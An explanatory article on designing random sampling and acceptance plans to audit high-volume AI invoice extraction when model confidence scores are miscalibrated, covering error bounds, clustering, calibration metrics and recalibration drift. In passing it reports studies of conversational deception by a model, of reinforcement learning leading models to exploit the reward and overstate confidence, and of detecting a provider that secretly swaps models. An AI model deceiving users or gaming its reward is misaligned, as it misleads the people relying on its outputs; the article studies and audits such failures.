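# Sampling Plans for Auditing High-Volume AI Outputs When the Model's Confidence Is Unreliable

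## What is being counted, and what a random sample shows

Sampling inspection, which comes from manufacturing, judges a large number of items by checking a few chosen at random. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's engineering handbook, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig popularised the method, and the US military first applied it to bullets during the Second World War. Because testing a bullet destroys it, the military could not test every one, but without any tests soldiers would have been issued duds. The same methods have long been used on paperwork. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), since cancelled, listed "data or records" among the items its plans could cover. The current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*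 (2026), applies to maintenance records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured components.

Suppose a company receives 100,000 supplier invoices a month. An AI model reads each one and writes ten fields into the accounts system: supplier, invoice number, date, currency, net amount, tax, total, bank account, purchase order and due date. The company's staff can check 1,000 invoices a month against the originals. The model attaches a confidence score to every field, but the company has found that a score of 0.98 does not mean a 98% chance of being right. The company has to choose which 1,000 invoices to check, and it wants to know what it can infer from them about the other 99,000.

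An error is an output, or a field within one, that fails a written standard of correctness; industrial texts call it a "defect". The error rate is the share of outputs in a stated population that are errors. A batch, or "lot" in industrial texts, is a set of outputs that the company accepts or rejects together. An audit sample is a set of outputs chosen by a known random procedure and then checked by an inspector. An output's inclusion probability is its known chance of being selected. If the company draws 1,000 of its 100,000 invoices by lottery, each has an inclusion probability of 1%.

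### Estimating, deciding and finding

The company might want its checkers to estimate the month's error rate, so it can report the rate or compare it with last month's. It might want them to help decide whether the batch can go forward to payment, or to find and correct wrong invoices before it pays them. A sample that suits one of these purposes can be a poor choice for another.

If 2,000 of the month's invoices are wrong, an error rate of 2%, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 of them. That is enough for a decent estimate of the error rate, but it leaves about 1,980 errors unfound. If the checkers instead take the 1,000 invoices with the lowest confidence scores, and half turn out to be wrong, they will correct 500. But anyone who reads that result as an estimate for the whole month will put the error rate at 50%, which is 25 times too high.

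For the purpose of finding errors, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses two measures, the share of all errors that the review catches and the error rate left among the outputs that nobody reviewed. A short identity connects them:

remaining error rate = π × (1 − R) / (1 − b)

Here π is the error rate before review, R the share of errors caught and b the share of outputs reviewed. The low-confidence review above has R = 25% and b = 1%, so the error rate among unreviewed invoices falls from 2% to 0.02 × 0.75 / 0.99, or about 1.5%. With π and b fixed, R and this remaining error rate determine each other, so a vendor who quotes both has supplied one piece of evidence. R is easy to compute on a test set with a known answer for every item. In live work nobody knows the total number of errors, and reviewing only suspicious invoices cannot reveal it, so a company that wants to know what share of errors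 it catches also needs a random sample.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) gives real figures for the same effect on an automatic scorer's precision, the share of its positive labels that hold up on checking. In one experimental condition, precision was 0.667 on 81 deliberately hard cases and 0.958 (23 of 24) in a representative audit. The corresponding figures were 0.633 and 0.966 in a second condition, and 0.684 and 0.794 in a third. The samples are small and many of the uncertainty intervals overlap, so the size of each gap is doubtful, but precision was higher in the representative audit in all three conditions, as one would expect.

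The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, allows them to pick out items that look suspicious or have a history of error. Under its standard *AS 1105*, however, they may not project the results from those items to the whole population. When an audit combines this approach with random sampling, *AS 2315* has auditors scale up the errors found in the random sample, then add the errors found in the items examined in full. In the standard's example, $3,000 of overstatement in a sample of every twentieth item becomes a projected $60,000.

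The difference between deciding and estimating is less obvious, because both can use a random sample. NIST warns that acceptance sampling is meant to decide whether a batch is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality. If a single error is enough to reject a batch, the checkers can stop at the first one they find, perhaps at the twelfth invoice. They can then reject the batch, but one error in twelve invoices, or 8%, is not a usable estimate of its error rate. If the true rate is 1%, estimates made by stopping at the first error will average more than 4%.

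### Choices that come before the draw

Someone has to write down what an error is. The Department of Defense defined a defect as any departure from specified requirements, so the hard part is writing the requirements. If the invoice has "Acme Limited" and the model writes "Acme Ltd", is that an error? If the model gives a due date that isn't on the invoice but follows correctly from the payment terms, is that an error?

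Rulings like these can change a measured rate considerably. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft pipeline for auditing generative AI and apply it to deception in conversation. They ran 120 test conversations with GPT-5.5 and had another instance of the model judge them. They then kept the conversations, the judge and the definitions of misconduct fixed, and changed only how much evidence the judge needed before marking a violation. Requiring more evidence raised the share of conversations rated compliant from about 80% to above 90%, so the failure rate fell by roughly half or more. Deception leaves more room for interpretation than an invoice total, so invoice fields should be less sensitive to the evidence standard. Supplier names and free-text descriptions probably fall in between.

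Errors also differ in severity. The military standard had three classes of defect. A critical defect was likely to endanger people or to stop a major item such as a ship or aircraft from doing its job; a major defect was likely to cause failure or materially reduce usability; a minor defect did neither. Part 46 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the revised US federal purchasing regulation, keeps nearly the same wording for supplies and services. An accounts department has to adapt these classes to its own errors. It might class a wrong bank account as critical, a wrong total or tax amount as major and a misspelt supplier name as minor. Each class then gets its own count and tolerable rate, because an overall error rate of 1% could mean a thousand misspellings or a thousand misdirected payments.

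The batch also needs a definition. The Department of Defense wanted each batch to consist, as far as practicable, of units of a single type, made under essentially the same conditions and at about the same time. For the invoices, that would mean one model version, one set of instructions to the model and one kind of document. Suppose 90,000 of the invoices are clean digital files with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10,000 are scans of handwritten forms with an error rate of 10%. The combined rate for the month is 1.45%, which doesn't describe either group. A company with a limit of 2% would release all 100,000 invoices, including 1,000 scans with errors. Batching by calendar month is convenient for the accounts department, but the inspectors don't have to do it that way.

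The unit that an inspector marks right or wrong can be a field or a whole invoice, and the choice can greatly change the error rate. If 1% of fields are wrong and errors are independent, an invoice with ten fields has a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99^10) of containing at least one error. If every field in an affected invoice is wrong, only 1% of invoices contain errors. A reported accuracy of "99%" without a unit could therefore mean that one invoice in a hundred needs correction, or about one in ten.

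The last choice is which list to sample from. If the model skips a page or drops a credit note, the accounts system has no record of it to sample. The PCAOB similarly notes that an auditor cannot detect unrecorded debts by sampling the recorded ones, and has to select from a source that includes them, such as later payments or shipping documents. For the invoices, that source is the incoming mail, so the checkers should sample the files received and look for what the model should have extracted from each. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, a study of receipts and forms, Gurram (2026) scores omissions separately from wrong values, which is sensible because an omitted field has no confidence score to compare with a cut-off.

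Sampling the discards also has limits. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey that used an automated pipeline to select research papers, drew random samples from the papers it kept and from three pools it dropped. A reader found one paper among the discards that belonged in the survey. The survey describes this as a bounded check that does not prove omissions were negligible, because the largest pool was sampled only thinly and papers that left the pipeline at some other points were not sampled at all.

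### Why chance, and why live outputs

Suppose checkers have examined 1,000 of a month's 100,000 invoices and found 10 errors, but nobody knows how they chose the 1,000. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) works out what the labels establish on their own. The other 99,000 invoices could all be right or all be wrong, so the month's error rate is somewhere between 0.01% and 99.01%. Narrowing that range requires knowing how the sample was chosen. When a confidence score influences which invoices are checked and nobody corrects for that, the checked cases underrepresent the errors that the model made confidently, which statisticians call verification bias.

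A random draw removes the problem if every output has a known, nonzero chance of being drawn. PCAOB also accepts "haphazard" selection, in which an auditor picks items without a system and tries not to favour any. That may give a fair cross-section, but the inclusion probabilities are unknown, so the bounds below do not apply. A proper draw takes very little effort. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* describes the usual method, which is to sort the identifiers, fix the seed of the random number generator, and select without replacement. Anyone can then repeat the draw and confirm that nobody swapped an awkward case for an easier one.

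The outputs should come from live operation because an error rate describes only the population it was measured on. Fogliato and colleagues apply their rates only to the conversations that their own test design produces. Extending those rates to deployment traffic would take a separate argument connecting the two, and adding test cases would only narrow the uncertainty about the test. Likewise, a vendor's 99% on sample invoices may be correct for those invoices but may not hold for this company, whose suppliers may send worse scans.

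The PCAOB cautions that people can perform a procedure differently when auditors are watching. Something similar can happen in an invoice pipeline. A clerk who knows which envelopes the auditors will look at may scan them with more care, and an engineer may send flagged items to a slower and better model. Drawing the sample only after the outputs are stored prevents this. The old military standard allowed inspectors to draw the sample during production, but only if they had settled the batch size beforehand.

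### From a count of errors to a bound

Once the draw is random, the mathematics is short. If a share p of outputs are errors, the number of errors X in a sample of n follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k items from n. (For a draw without replacement from a fixed batch this is an approximation, and a very good one while the sample is a small part of the batch.) With p = 1% and n = 1,000 the expected number of errors is 10, but it will vary between about 4 and 16 from month to month by luck alone. A manager who sees 6 errors in May and 13 in June has no good reason to think that the model got worse.

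The question normally runs the other way, from the errors found to the rate behind them. The exact upper confidence bound, due to Clopper and Pearson, answers it as follows. Having found x errors, look for the rate p at which a sample would show x errors or fewer with probability exactly d:

P(X ≤ x, given p) = d

With d = 5% this gives a 95% upper bound. Any higher rate would have produced so few errors less than one time in twenty. The bounds for a sample of 1,000 are:

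| Errors found in 1,000 | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Wrong invoices at that bound, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% | 300 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% | 630 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% | 1,050 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.69% | 1,690 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 2.89% | 2,890 |

Each severity class has its own upper bound. If a sample contains ten errors and one is major, the upper bound is 1.69% for all errors and 0.47% for major ones. These bounds account only for sampling error. If a checker misses an error, such as a wrong total, every row of the table is too optimistic.

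The first row is a special case worth having as a formula. A sample of n contains no errors with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to d, the accepted chance of missing an error rate of p, and solving for n gives the zero-error rule:

n = ln(d) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1% and d = 5%, the formula gives 298.07, so the company must check 299 invoices and find no errors. For p = 0.1%, it must check 2,995. When d = 5%, the required sample size is about 3 divided by the error rate, p.

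The formula does not include the size of the batch, so a clean sample of 299 is as good for ten million invoices as for 100,000. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for checking whether an AI provider runs the model it sells, relies on the same property. In its example, a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test detects 1% of the cheating it audits, so each audited request has a one in a thousand chance of exposing the provider. Auditing about 3,000 requests therefore gives a 95% chance of detecting the cheating, even if the service handles billions of requests a day.

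A batch can contain many errors and still produce a clean sample. If the true error rate is 0.5%, so that 500 of the month's invoices are wrong, a sample of 299 will contain no errors 22% of the time. The rule also rejects the other 78% of such batches, even though their error rate is half the 1% limit. Plans that allow some errors in the sample reject fewer of these batches but require a larger sample.

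### Rare and severe errors

Suppose the model puts a stranger's bank account on one invoice in 100,000. Under the zero-error rule, the company would need to check about 300,000 invoices, three times the monthly volume, and find them all error-free. At 1,000 checks a month, this would take 25 years, and the company would surely replace the model several times in that period. On average, one such invoice occurs each month, and it has a 1% chance of being in the sample.

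No refinement of random sampling with manual checking gets around this. The Department of Defense stated that its tables were for tolerated defect rates of 0.01% or more, and were unsuitable where quality is measured in defects per million. Even when computers do the checking, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling computationally infeasible for failure probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts many outputs and repeatedly shifts effort towards the unfinished ones that look likelier to end in the failure, using the model's internal activity as a guide. This was more efficient than direct sampling on safety-related tasks. However, it requires generating outputs from the model at will and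 recognising the failure automatically, so it suits testing before deployment better than checking existing outputs such as last month's invoices.

Industry does not rely on samples to catch such errors. For critical characteristics, *MIL-STD-1916*, a later US military standard, requires automated screening of the product or a fail-safe manufacturing process, and uses sampling only to verify that the screening works. PCAOB similarly tells auditors to examine every item for which they cannot justify accepting any sampling risk. The invoice company could compare the bank account on every invoice with its register of suppliers and hold each mismatch for a person to review. The checkers would then use their sample to test whether the comparison works.

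### Errors that come together

The binomial formula assumes that each checked item is a separate trial. Fields on one invoice are not. A crooked scan or an unfamiliar layout tends to spoil several at once, so ten fields from one invoice carry less information than ten fields from ten invoices. Let m be the number of fields checked per document and r the correlation between errors in two fields of the same document. The variance of the estimated error rate is then larger than the binomial one by the design effect:

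design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

The design effect is 1 when r is 0, so the sample size stays the same. If r is 1, all ten fields in a document pass or fail together, so the design effect is 10 and checking more than one field adds no information. With ten fields and a correlation of about 0.13, the design effect is 2.15, the same figure Gurram measured on receipts. To keep the strength of the original plan, the company multiplies the sample by this factor, so 299 fields become about 643. For the zero-error rule, this adjustment is an approximation, exact only when errors are fully independent or when whole documents fail together.

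In the formula, m is the number of fields the inspector checks per document, however many the document contains. If the company drew 299 single fields from the month's million, nearly all would come from different invoices, and clustering would hardly matter. But the inspector would have to open about 299 originals, compared with 65 for a sample of 643 fields at ten per invoice. If finding and opening the original is most of the work, the clustered sample may take less effort despite its design effect. It would be wrong for the company to check ten fields on each of 30 invoices and report the result as though it came from 300 independent trials.

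Clustering also occurs above the document level. Fogliato and colleagues point out that when many test cases come from one template, they provide less information than the sample size implies, and the intervals may be too narrow. Invoices from one supplier similarly share a template. A random sample drawn across the month can still support a claim about that month. But a claim about next month, when a large supplier may change its layout, rests on fewer independent cases than there are invoices in the sample.

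### Terms for confidence scores

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of outputs that are correct at that confidence, so about 90% of fields scored 0.9 should be right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct outputs above errors. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen error, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model can have either quality without the other. If a model gives every field 0.95 and is right 95% of the time, it has perfect calibration but no discrimination. If it gives 0.99 to every correct field and 0.98 to every wrong one, it is badly calibrated, but a cut-off between the two scores would separate right from wrong perfectly.

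Many companies use such a cut-off to release outputs without human review. The outputs above it form the accepted tier. Coverage is the share of all outputs in that tier, and selective risk is the error rate within it. If 60,000 of the 100,000 invoices pass the cut-off and 600 of those are wrong, coverage is 60% and selective risk is 1%.

Selective risk is the error rate within the accepted tier, so a random sample from that tier bounds it in the same way, even if the model's scores are unreliable as probabilities. Gurram had three people check 149 fields sampled from an accepted tier, without seeing the model's scores or one another's answers. They found 2 errors, a rate of 1.3%, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 4.8%. The sample was large enough to show that the tier met its 10% target, but far too small to show a rate below 1%.

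## What an unreliable confidence score can still tell an auditor

Random sampling can bound selective risk no matter how poor the confidence scores are. But scores that rank outputs well let the company release more invoices at the same selective risk and help reviewers find more errors per hour.

### Where the scores come from

The easiest score to obtain is stated confidence, a number the prompt asks the model to write next to its answer. Choi and colleagues, for example, asked each model for an answer, a justification of at most 30 words, and a whole number from 1 to 100 for the probability that the answer was correct.

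A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words and numbers, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software can record the probabilities of the tokens that form an extracted value and combine them, usually as a geometric mean so that values don't score lower just because they are longer. Suppose the model writes the total 4,718.50 in four tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.70 and 0.99. The geometric mean is 0.91, which seems high even though other tokens had a combined probability of 0.30 at the third step.

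Some providers do not supply token probabilities. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, could not use them to score GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro because neither model exposed them at the time of testing. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, includes an error message indicating that reasoning models do not support them. A user's post on Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reports the same problem with those models.

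The company can measure agreement between repeated samples without help from the provider. It runs the same extraction five times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how many runs return the same value. Five runs cost five times as much as one and can produce only six different scores, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5.

### How each score fails

Models tend to state high confidence and to repeat the same few figures. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. An auditor cannot use a confidence cut-off to separate invoices that all have a score of 95%.

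More recent models also overstate their confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, using a preregistered analysis plan. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on the easiest ones. When they predicted a person's age at death to within a year, their mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. If invoices follow this pattern, subtracting the average nine-point gap from every score would leave scores too high for handwritten scans and too low for clean digital files.

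Confidence scores seem to be unreliable partly because of how models are trained. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues found that base models, which have learned only to predict the next token, are well calibrated on open-ended questions when calibration is measured using repeated sampling. Commercial models go through further training, and *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that training on example answers produces good calibration, while reinforcement learning produces overconfidence because the model learns to exploit the reward. In its tests on a small open model, training on examples cut the calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while two methods based on rewards or preferences made confidence less reliable.

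*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that a model's confidence was up to 26% higher for its own answer than for an identical answer from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence. The invoice company could easily try this by asking for the score in a separate request that presents the extracted value as a clerk's entry.

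Token probabilities have a different weakness, because they measure how predictable a string is given the preceding text, not the chance that it matches the invoice. If a smudge makes a 7 look like a 1, the model may give the wrong digit a probability near 100%.

Token probabilities depend heavily on the text that precedes the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers from five open models on four sets of questions, kept the answers and their correctness fixed, and changed only the prompt under which the token probabilities were read. After a bare question, the mean score was 0.149 and its AUROC was 0.568, little better than chance. After the prompt that had produced the answers, the mean was 0.732 and the AUROC 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, which is better than token probabilities under the first prompt but worse under the second, and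 many studies don't report which prompt they used. A company that uses token probabilities should record them during the extraction itself and expect them to change whenever someone edits the prompt.

Repeated sampling detects an error only if the error varies between runs. If the model reads the smudged 7 as a 1 every time, the wrong total scores 5 out of 5, the same as a clearly legible one. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this on trivia and science questions by asking each question 15 more times and separating the errors that a model repeated every time from those that changed. A score based on the variation between samples had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the changing errors. On the repeated ones it was 0.36 to 0.54, so at best the score was barely better than chance, and at worst it ranked errors above correct answers. Larger models made fewer changing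 errors but about as many repeated ones, which suggests that repeated sampling misses a larger share of their errors. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, gives the same explanation for why agreement across five runs had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.73 on documents.

### Two scores on ten invoices

These failures can affect the level of the scores, their order, or both. Suppose the company has ten invoices, of which two are wrong, and two scores to choose from:

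| Invoice | Correct? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 2 | yes | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 3 | yes | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 4 | yes | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 5 | yes | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 6 | yes | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| 7 | yes | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 8 | yes | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| 9 | no | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 10 | no | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Score A averages 0.968 although only 80% of the invoices are correct, so it is badly calibrated. But the two incorrect invoices have the lowest scores, so its AUROC is 1. Score B averages exactly 0.80, which matches the overall accuracy, but one in five invoices is wrong whether the score is 0.88 or 0.72, so its AUROC is 0.5.

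| Job | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the number of errors without checking | 0.3 (the truth is 2) | 2 |
| Find errors with two checks, lowest scores first | finds 2 | finds 0.4 on average |
| Release the five highest scores unreviewed | 0 errors | 1 error |
| Check whenever the expected loss exceeds the cost of a check | checks none | checks all ten |

For the last row, suppose a check costs $5 and a wrong payment costs $50, so a check is worth making when the chance of error is above 10%. Score A, taken literally, never implies a chance above 8%, so the company would check nothing and lose $100. Under Score B, it would check everything and spend only $50. If it knew from earlier labelled invoices that the wrong ones all score below 0.95 on A, it could spend $10 on two checks and lose nothing to wrong payments.

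Labelled examples can correct the level of Score A, but no adjustment to Score B's numbers will make it separate good invoices from bad. An auditor who uses a score only to divide outputs into groups, then samples each group at random, can still get a valid estimate even if the score has both defects. Choi and colleagues used miscalibrated scores this way in a simulated audit.

### What expected calibration error measures

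Most studies summarise calibration in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort N outputs into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width. For each bin m, let n_m be the number of outputs, a_m the share that are correct and c_m their mean confidence. Then:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |a_m − c_m|

All ten of Score A's values fall in the top bin, so its ECE is |0.80 − 0.968| = 0.168. Score B's values fall in two bins, and its ECE is 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.88| + 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.72| = 0.08. With two wide bins instead of ten, B's ECE falls to zero, while A's stays at 0.168. ECE is lower for Score B with either set of bins, even though B cannot be used to find errors.

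The absolute value also removes the direction of the error, so Michael and colleagues reported overconfidence separately. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that averaging can also hide a badly calibrated group. In the month that mixed clean files with handwritten scans, 1.45% of all invoices were wrong. If every invoice had a score of 0.9855, the ECE would be zero, but 10% of the scans were wrong, so their scores would be more than eight percentage points too high.

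ECE can also mislead when comparing models, because it depends partly on accuracy. If a model gives every answer the same confidence q and is right a share a of the time, its ECE is |a − q|. Two models that always state 100% will have ECEs of 0.10 and 0.30 if they are right 90% and 70% of the time, although their confidence is equally uninformative. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, found a correlation of −0.67 between differences in accuracy and differences in ECE across real models, and that controlling for accuracy often changed which model in a pair was better calibrated. A fall in ECE after an upgrade may only mean that the new model makes fewer mistakes.

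A score can have a low ECE and a high AUROC and still save little work. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan P M, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on for extraction systems that finds where each value sits on the page and scores the value and the location separately. On one set of forms, an early version found the right location for only 1.9% of fields. Its location score was low for nearly every field, which gave an ECE of 0.006 and an AUROC of 0.980, but it accepted only 1% of the fields. A company should therefore also ask for the coverage at its chosen cut-off.

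The unit matters as much for confidence scores as it does for error rates. In one of Goh and Mueller's tests, on extracting personal data, GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right but only 46% of documents entirely right. An auditor therefore can't use a score of 0.98 that is well calibrated for fields to decide whether to accept a whole document.

### How large the gaps are

Choi and colleagues measured calibration on two public sets of exam questions, using ten model runs on 8,000 text-only questions from MMLU-Pro and eight on 1,000 questions with images from MMMU-Pro. On the text questions, answers with higher confidence were usually more accurate, but some models overstated their accuracy much more than others. On the image questions, all eight models were overconfident on average. Their accuracy ranged from 27.2% to 63.5%, and the gap between mean confidence and accuracy reached 59.6 points.

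A model can have a gap that wide only if it is wrong most of the time. But even the best calibrated model, Claude Sonnet 5, had a gap of 10.1 points and an ECE of 0.108. ECE can never be smaller than the average gap, and here the two are nearly equal, so almost all of that model's miscalibration was overconfidence.

These results are good evidence against reading a score as a probability, but the invoice company can't use them to estimate the gap between confidence and accuracy in its own outputs. The questions were multiple-choice and many were hard, while a model copying fields from an invoice will be right far more often. Other work also suggests that calibration depends heavily on the task. In *BAS* (2026), leading models had an ECE close to zero on medical multiple-choice questions but were severely overconfident on more challenging material.

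Training a model to be calibrated on one task helps only partly with others. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems and improved their calibration on science and trivia questions, but clear deviations remained. *Confidence is Not Universal* (ICML) divides tasks into a reasoning family and a retrieval or copying family. Calibration training carried over to other tasks in the same family, but it worsened both calibration and accuracy on tasks in the other family. Invoice extraction is mostly copying, so a vendor's calibration results on reasoning tests are weak evidence of calibration on invoices.

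### Evidence from outside the model

All three scores depend on the same model reading the same page. A separate reading of the page, or a measure of how legible it is, can expose errors that the model's own probabilities don't reflect. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026), a study from the software company Perfios, combined several such signals on real invoices.

The system has GPT-4o read each document twice. One prompt, called Hunter, requires a value for every named field, so the model tends to invent values for fields that are missing. The other, Mapper, has the model scan the whole document and list the values it finds, but the model tends to miss inconspicuous ones. Separate text-recognition software (OCR) also reads the page and reports each word's position and how clearly it could read that word.

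The system uses these readings to compute 40 measurements for each field, including token probabilities from both prompts, whether the value appears in the OCR text, how sharp the image is at that spot, whether Hunter and Mapper agree, and how far apart on the page they found the value. A classifier built from decision trees then learns from fields with known correct values to predict whether a new value is right. Kumar used 1,072 fields for training and 267 for testing, and GPT-4o had got about 73% of them right.

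| Score | AUROC on 267 fields |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Mean token probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.744 |
| Classifier, token probabilities only | 0.880 |
| Classifier, OCR evidence only | 0.896 |
| Classifier, everything except Mapper | 0.911 |
| Classifier, all signals | 0.928 |

The largest improvement, from 0.705 to 0.880, requires no OCR or image measurements. The classifier at that step is trained on labelled fields to weigh the lowest token probability, the spread and similar statistics from both prompts. Kumar concludes that document quality is a better guide than the model's own uncertainty, but the difference between 0.896 and 0.880 could easily be due to chance in a test set with about 71 errors. The gain from combining all the signals is more convincing.

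One of Kumar's headline results, 99.1% accuracy when the system accepts 80% of fields, cannot be right as stated. Only 73.3% of all fields are correct, so even a perfect ranking could reach at most 73.3 / 80, or 91.6%. The abstract gives the same 99.1% for the "top confidence band", which is possible if that band is small enough. A buyer can check any vendor's claim this way, because accuracy in the accepted tier can never exceed overall accuracy divided by the share of outputs accepted.

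Hunter and Mapper also both use GPT-4o, so a digit that it always misreads may pass both. A different model is less likely to make the same mistake. Among questions on which one model repeated an error every time, Tan and colleagues found that a second model from another developer consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Goh and Mueller also use a second model, which checks each output in five separate requests and needs no labelled data. Their scores beat the alternatives on all four of their test sets, though both authors work for Cleanlab, the company that developed the method.

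Outside evidence may also stay more reliable when documents change. Harikrishnan P M and colleagues tested their system on two kinds of form that were not in its training data. A simple check against OCR text, combined with token probabilities, gave AUROCs of 0.778 and 0.765 for judging whether the system had found the right place on the page. Adding data from inside the model lowered them to 0.636 and 0.739, although this data had helped on familiar documents. The two versions were about equally good at judging whether the value itself was right.

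### Recalibration and why it wears off

Recalibration replaces a raw score with the accuracy measured at that score. The company draws outputs at random, has inspectors label them, and groups them by score. If 400 labelled fields score 0.98 and 28 of them are wrong, the recalibrated score is 0.93. Isotonic regression, a common method, merges neighbouring groups until accuracy never falls as the score rises. Logistic regression fits a smooth curve instead, which needs fewer labels but assumes the curve has the right shape.

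In Kumar's test, isotonic regression cut the ECE from 0.199 to 0.034. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.928 to 0.926, because recalibration keeps outputs in the same order, apart from creating some ties. For the same reason, it could not fix Score B's ranking of outputs.

The correction holds only while the relationship between scores and errors stays the same. As *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) notes, that relationship changes when the overall rate of success does. In the simplest case, correct and wrong outputs each keep their usual spread of scores, and only the proportion of wrong ones changes. The odds of an error at any given score then change by the same factor as the overall odds:

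new odds at a score = old odds at that score × (new overall odds / old overall odds)

Suppose the company recalibrates the scores while 2% of fields are wrong, so that a score of 0.99 correctly means a 1% chance of error. A batch of poor scans then raises the overall error rate to 10%. The overall odds of error rise from 0.0204 to 0.111, a factor of 5.4, and the chance of error at a score of 0.99 rises from 1% to 5.2%. The scores still rank fields as well as before, so checking the AUROC would not reveal the problem.

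The spread of scores often changes as well. With one version of the system by Harikrishnan P M and colleagues, the ECE for extracted values rose from 0.039 on familiar documents to 0.308 and 0.481 on the two new kinds of form, while the AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.622 and 0.793. Kumar's classifier kept an AUROC of 0.858 when it moved from invoices to shop receipts, but its ECE was 0.237 until a new correction using labelled receipts reduced it to 0.025. Kumar suggests that about 165 labels may be enough for a new kind of document, but the study's five-fold cross-validation would normally fit each correction on four-fifths of the 828 receipt fields, or about 660.

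With about 120 labelled fields from each of two new kinds of form, Harikrishnan P M and colleagues raised the AUROC of their location score from 0.641 to 0.905 on one and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the other. Starting from the old classifier worked better than training a new one on the same labels. These results are for locations on the page and may not hold for the values themselves. About 120 labels are also too few to show that an accepted tier is safe. If inspectors drew 120 fields at random from the tier and found no errors, the 95% upper bound on its selective risk would still be 2.5%.

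## How many outputs to inspect: fixed acceptance plans

The zero-error rule with 299 checks seldom releases a batch with 1% errors, but it also holds back many batches that are good enough. An acceptance plan (n, c) can limit both mistakes. The company inspects n random outputs and accepts the batch if at most c are errors.

### Designing the plan

The company first chooses four numbers. The acceptable error rate is one at which it wants batches to pass, say 0.2%, or 200 wrong invoices in 100,000. The unacceptable rate is one at which it wants them stopped, say 1%. The producer's risk is the chance that the plan rejects a batch at the acceptable rate, and the consumer's risk is the chance that it accepts a batch at the unacceptable rate. Suppose the company sets both risks at 5%. In manufacturing, the seller usually bears the first risk and the buyer the second. Here the company bears both,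 since a needless rejection wastes staff time and delays payments, and a wrong acceptance lets bad payments through.

If the true error rate is p, the binomial formula gives the chance of acceptance:

P(accept) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k = 0, 1, ..., c

The probability of acceptance must be at least 95% when p is 0.2% and at most 5% when p is 1%. For a given c, a larger sample makes acceptance less likely, so the first condition sets a maximum for n and the second sets a minimum. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard search, which starts at c = 0, calculates both limits, and repeats with c raised by one until the minimum is no longer above the maximum.

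| Errors allowed (c) | Largest n that keeps the producer's risk to 5% | Smallest n that keeps the consumer's risk to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 299 |
| 1 | 178 | 473 |
| 2 | 409 | 628 |
| 3 | 683 | 773 |
| 4 | 986 | 913 |

With c = 4, any sample size from 913 to 986 meets both conditions. The company should use the smallest, checking 913 invoices and releasing the batch if it finds four errors or fewer. That just fits within its 1,000 checks a month.

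The sample size depends heavily on the gap between the two rates. If the acceptable rate were 0.5% instead of 0.2%, the company would need about 3,100 checks, because 0.5% is much harder to distinguish from 1%. The risks matter less. With the acceptable rate kept at 0.2%, raising the consumer's risk to 10% would cut the sample to about 670.

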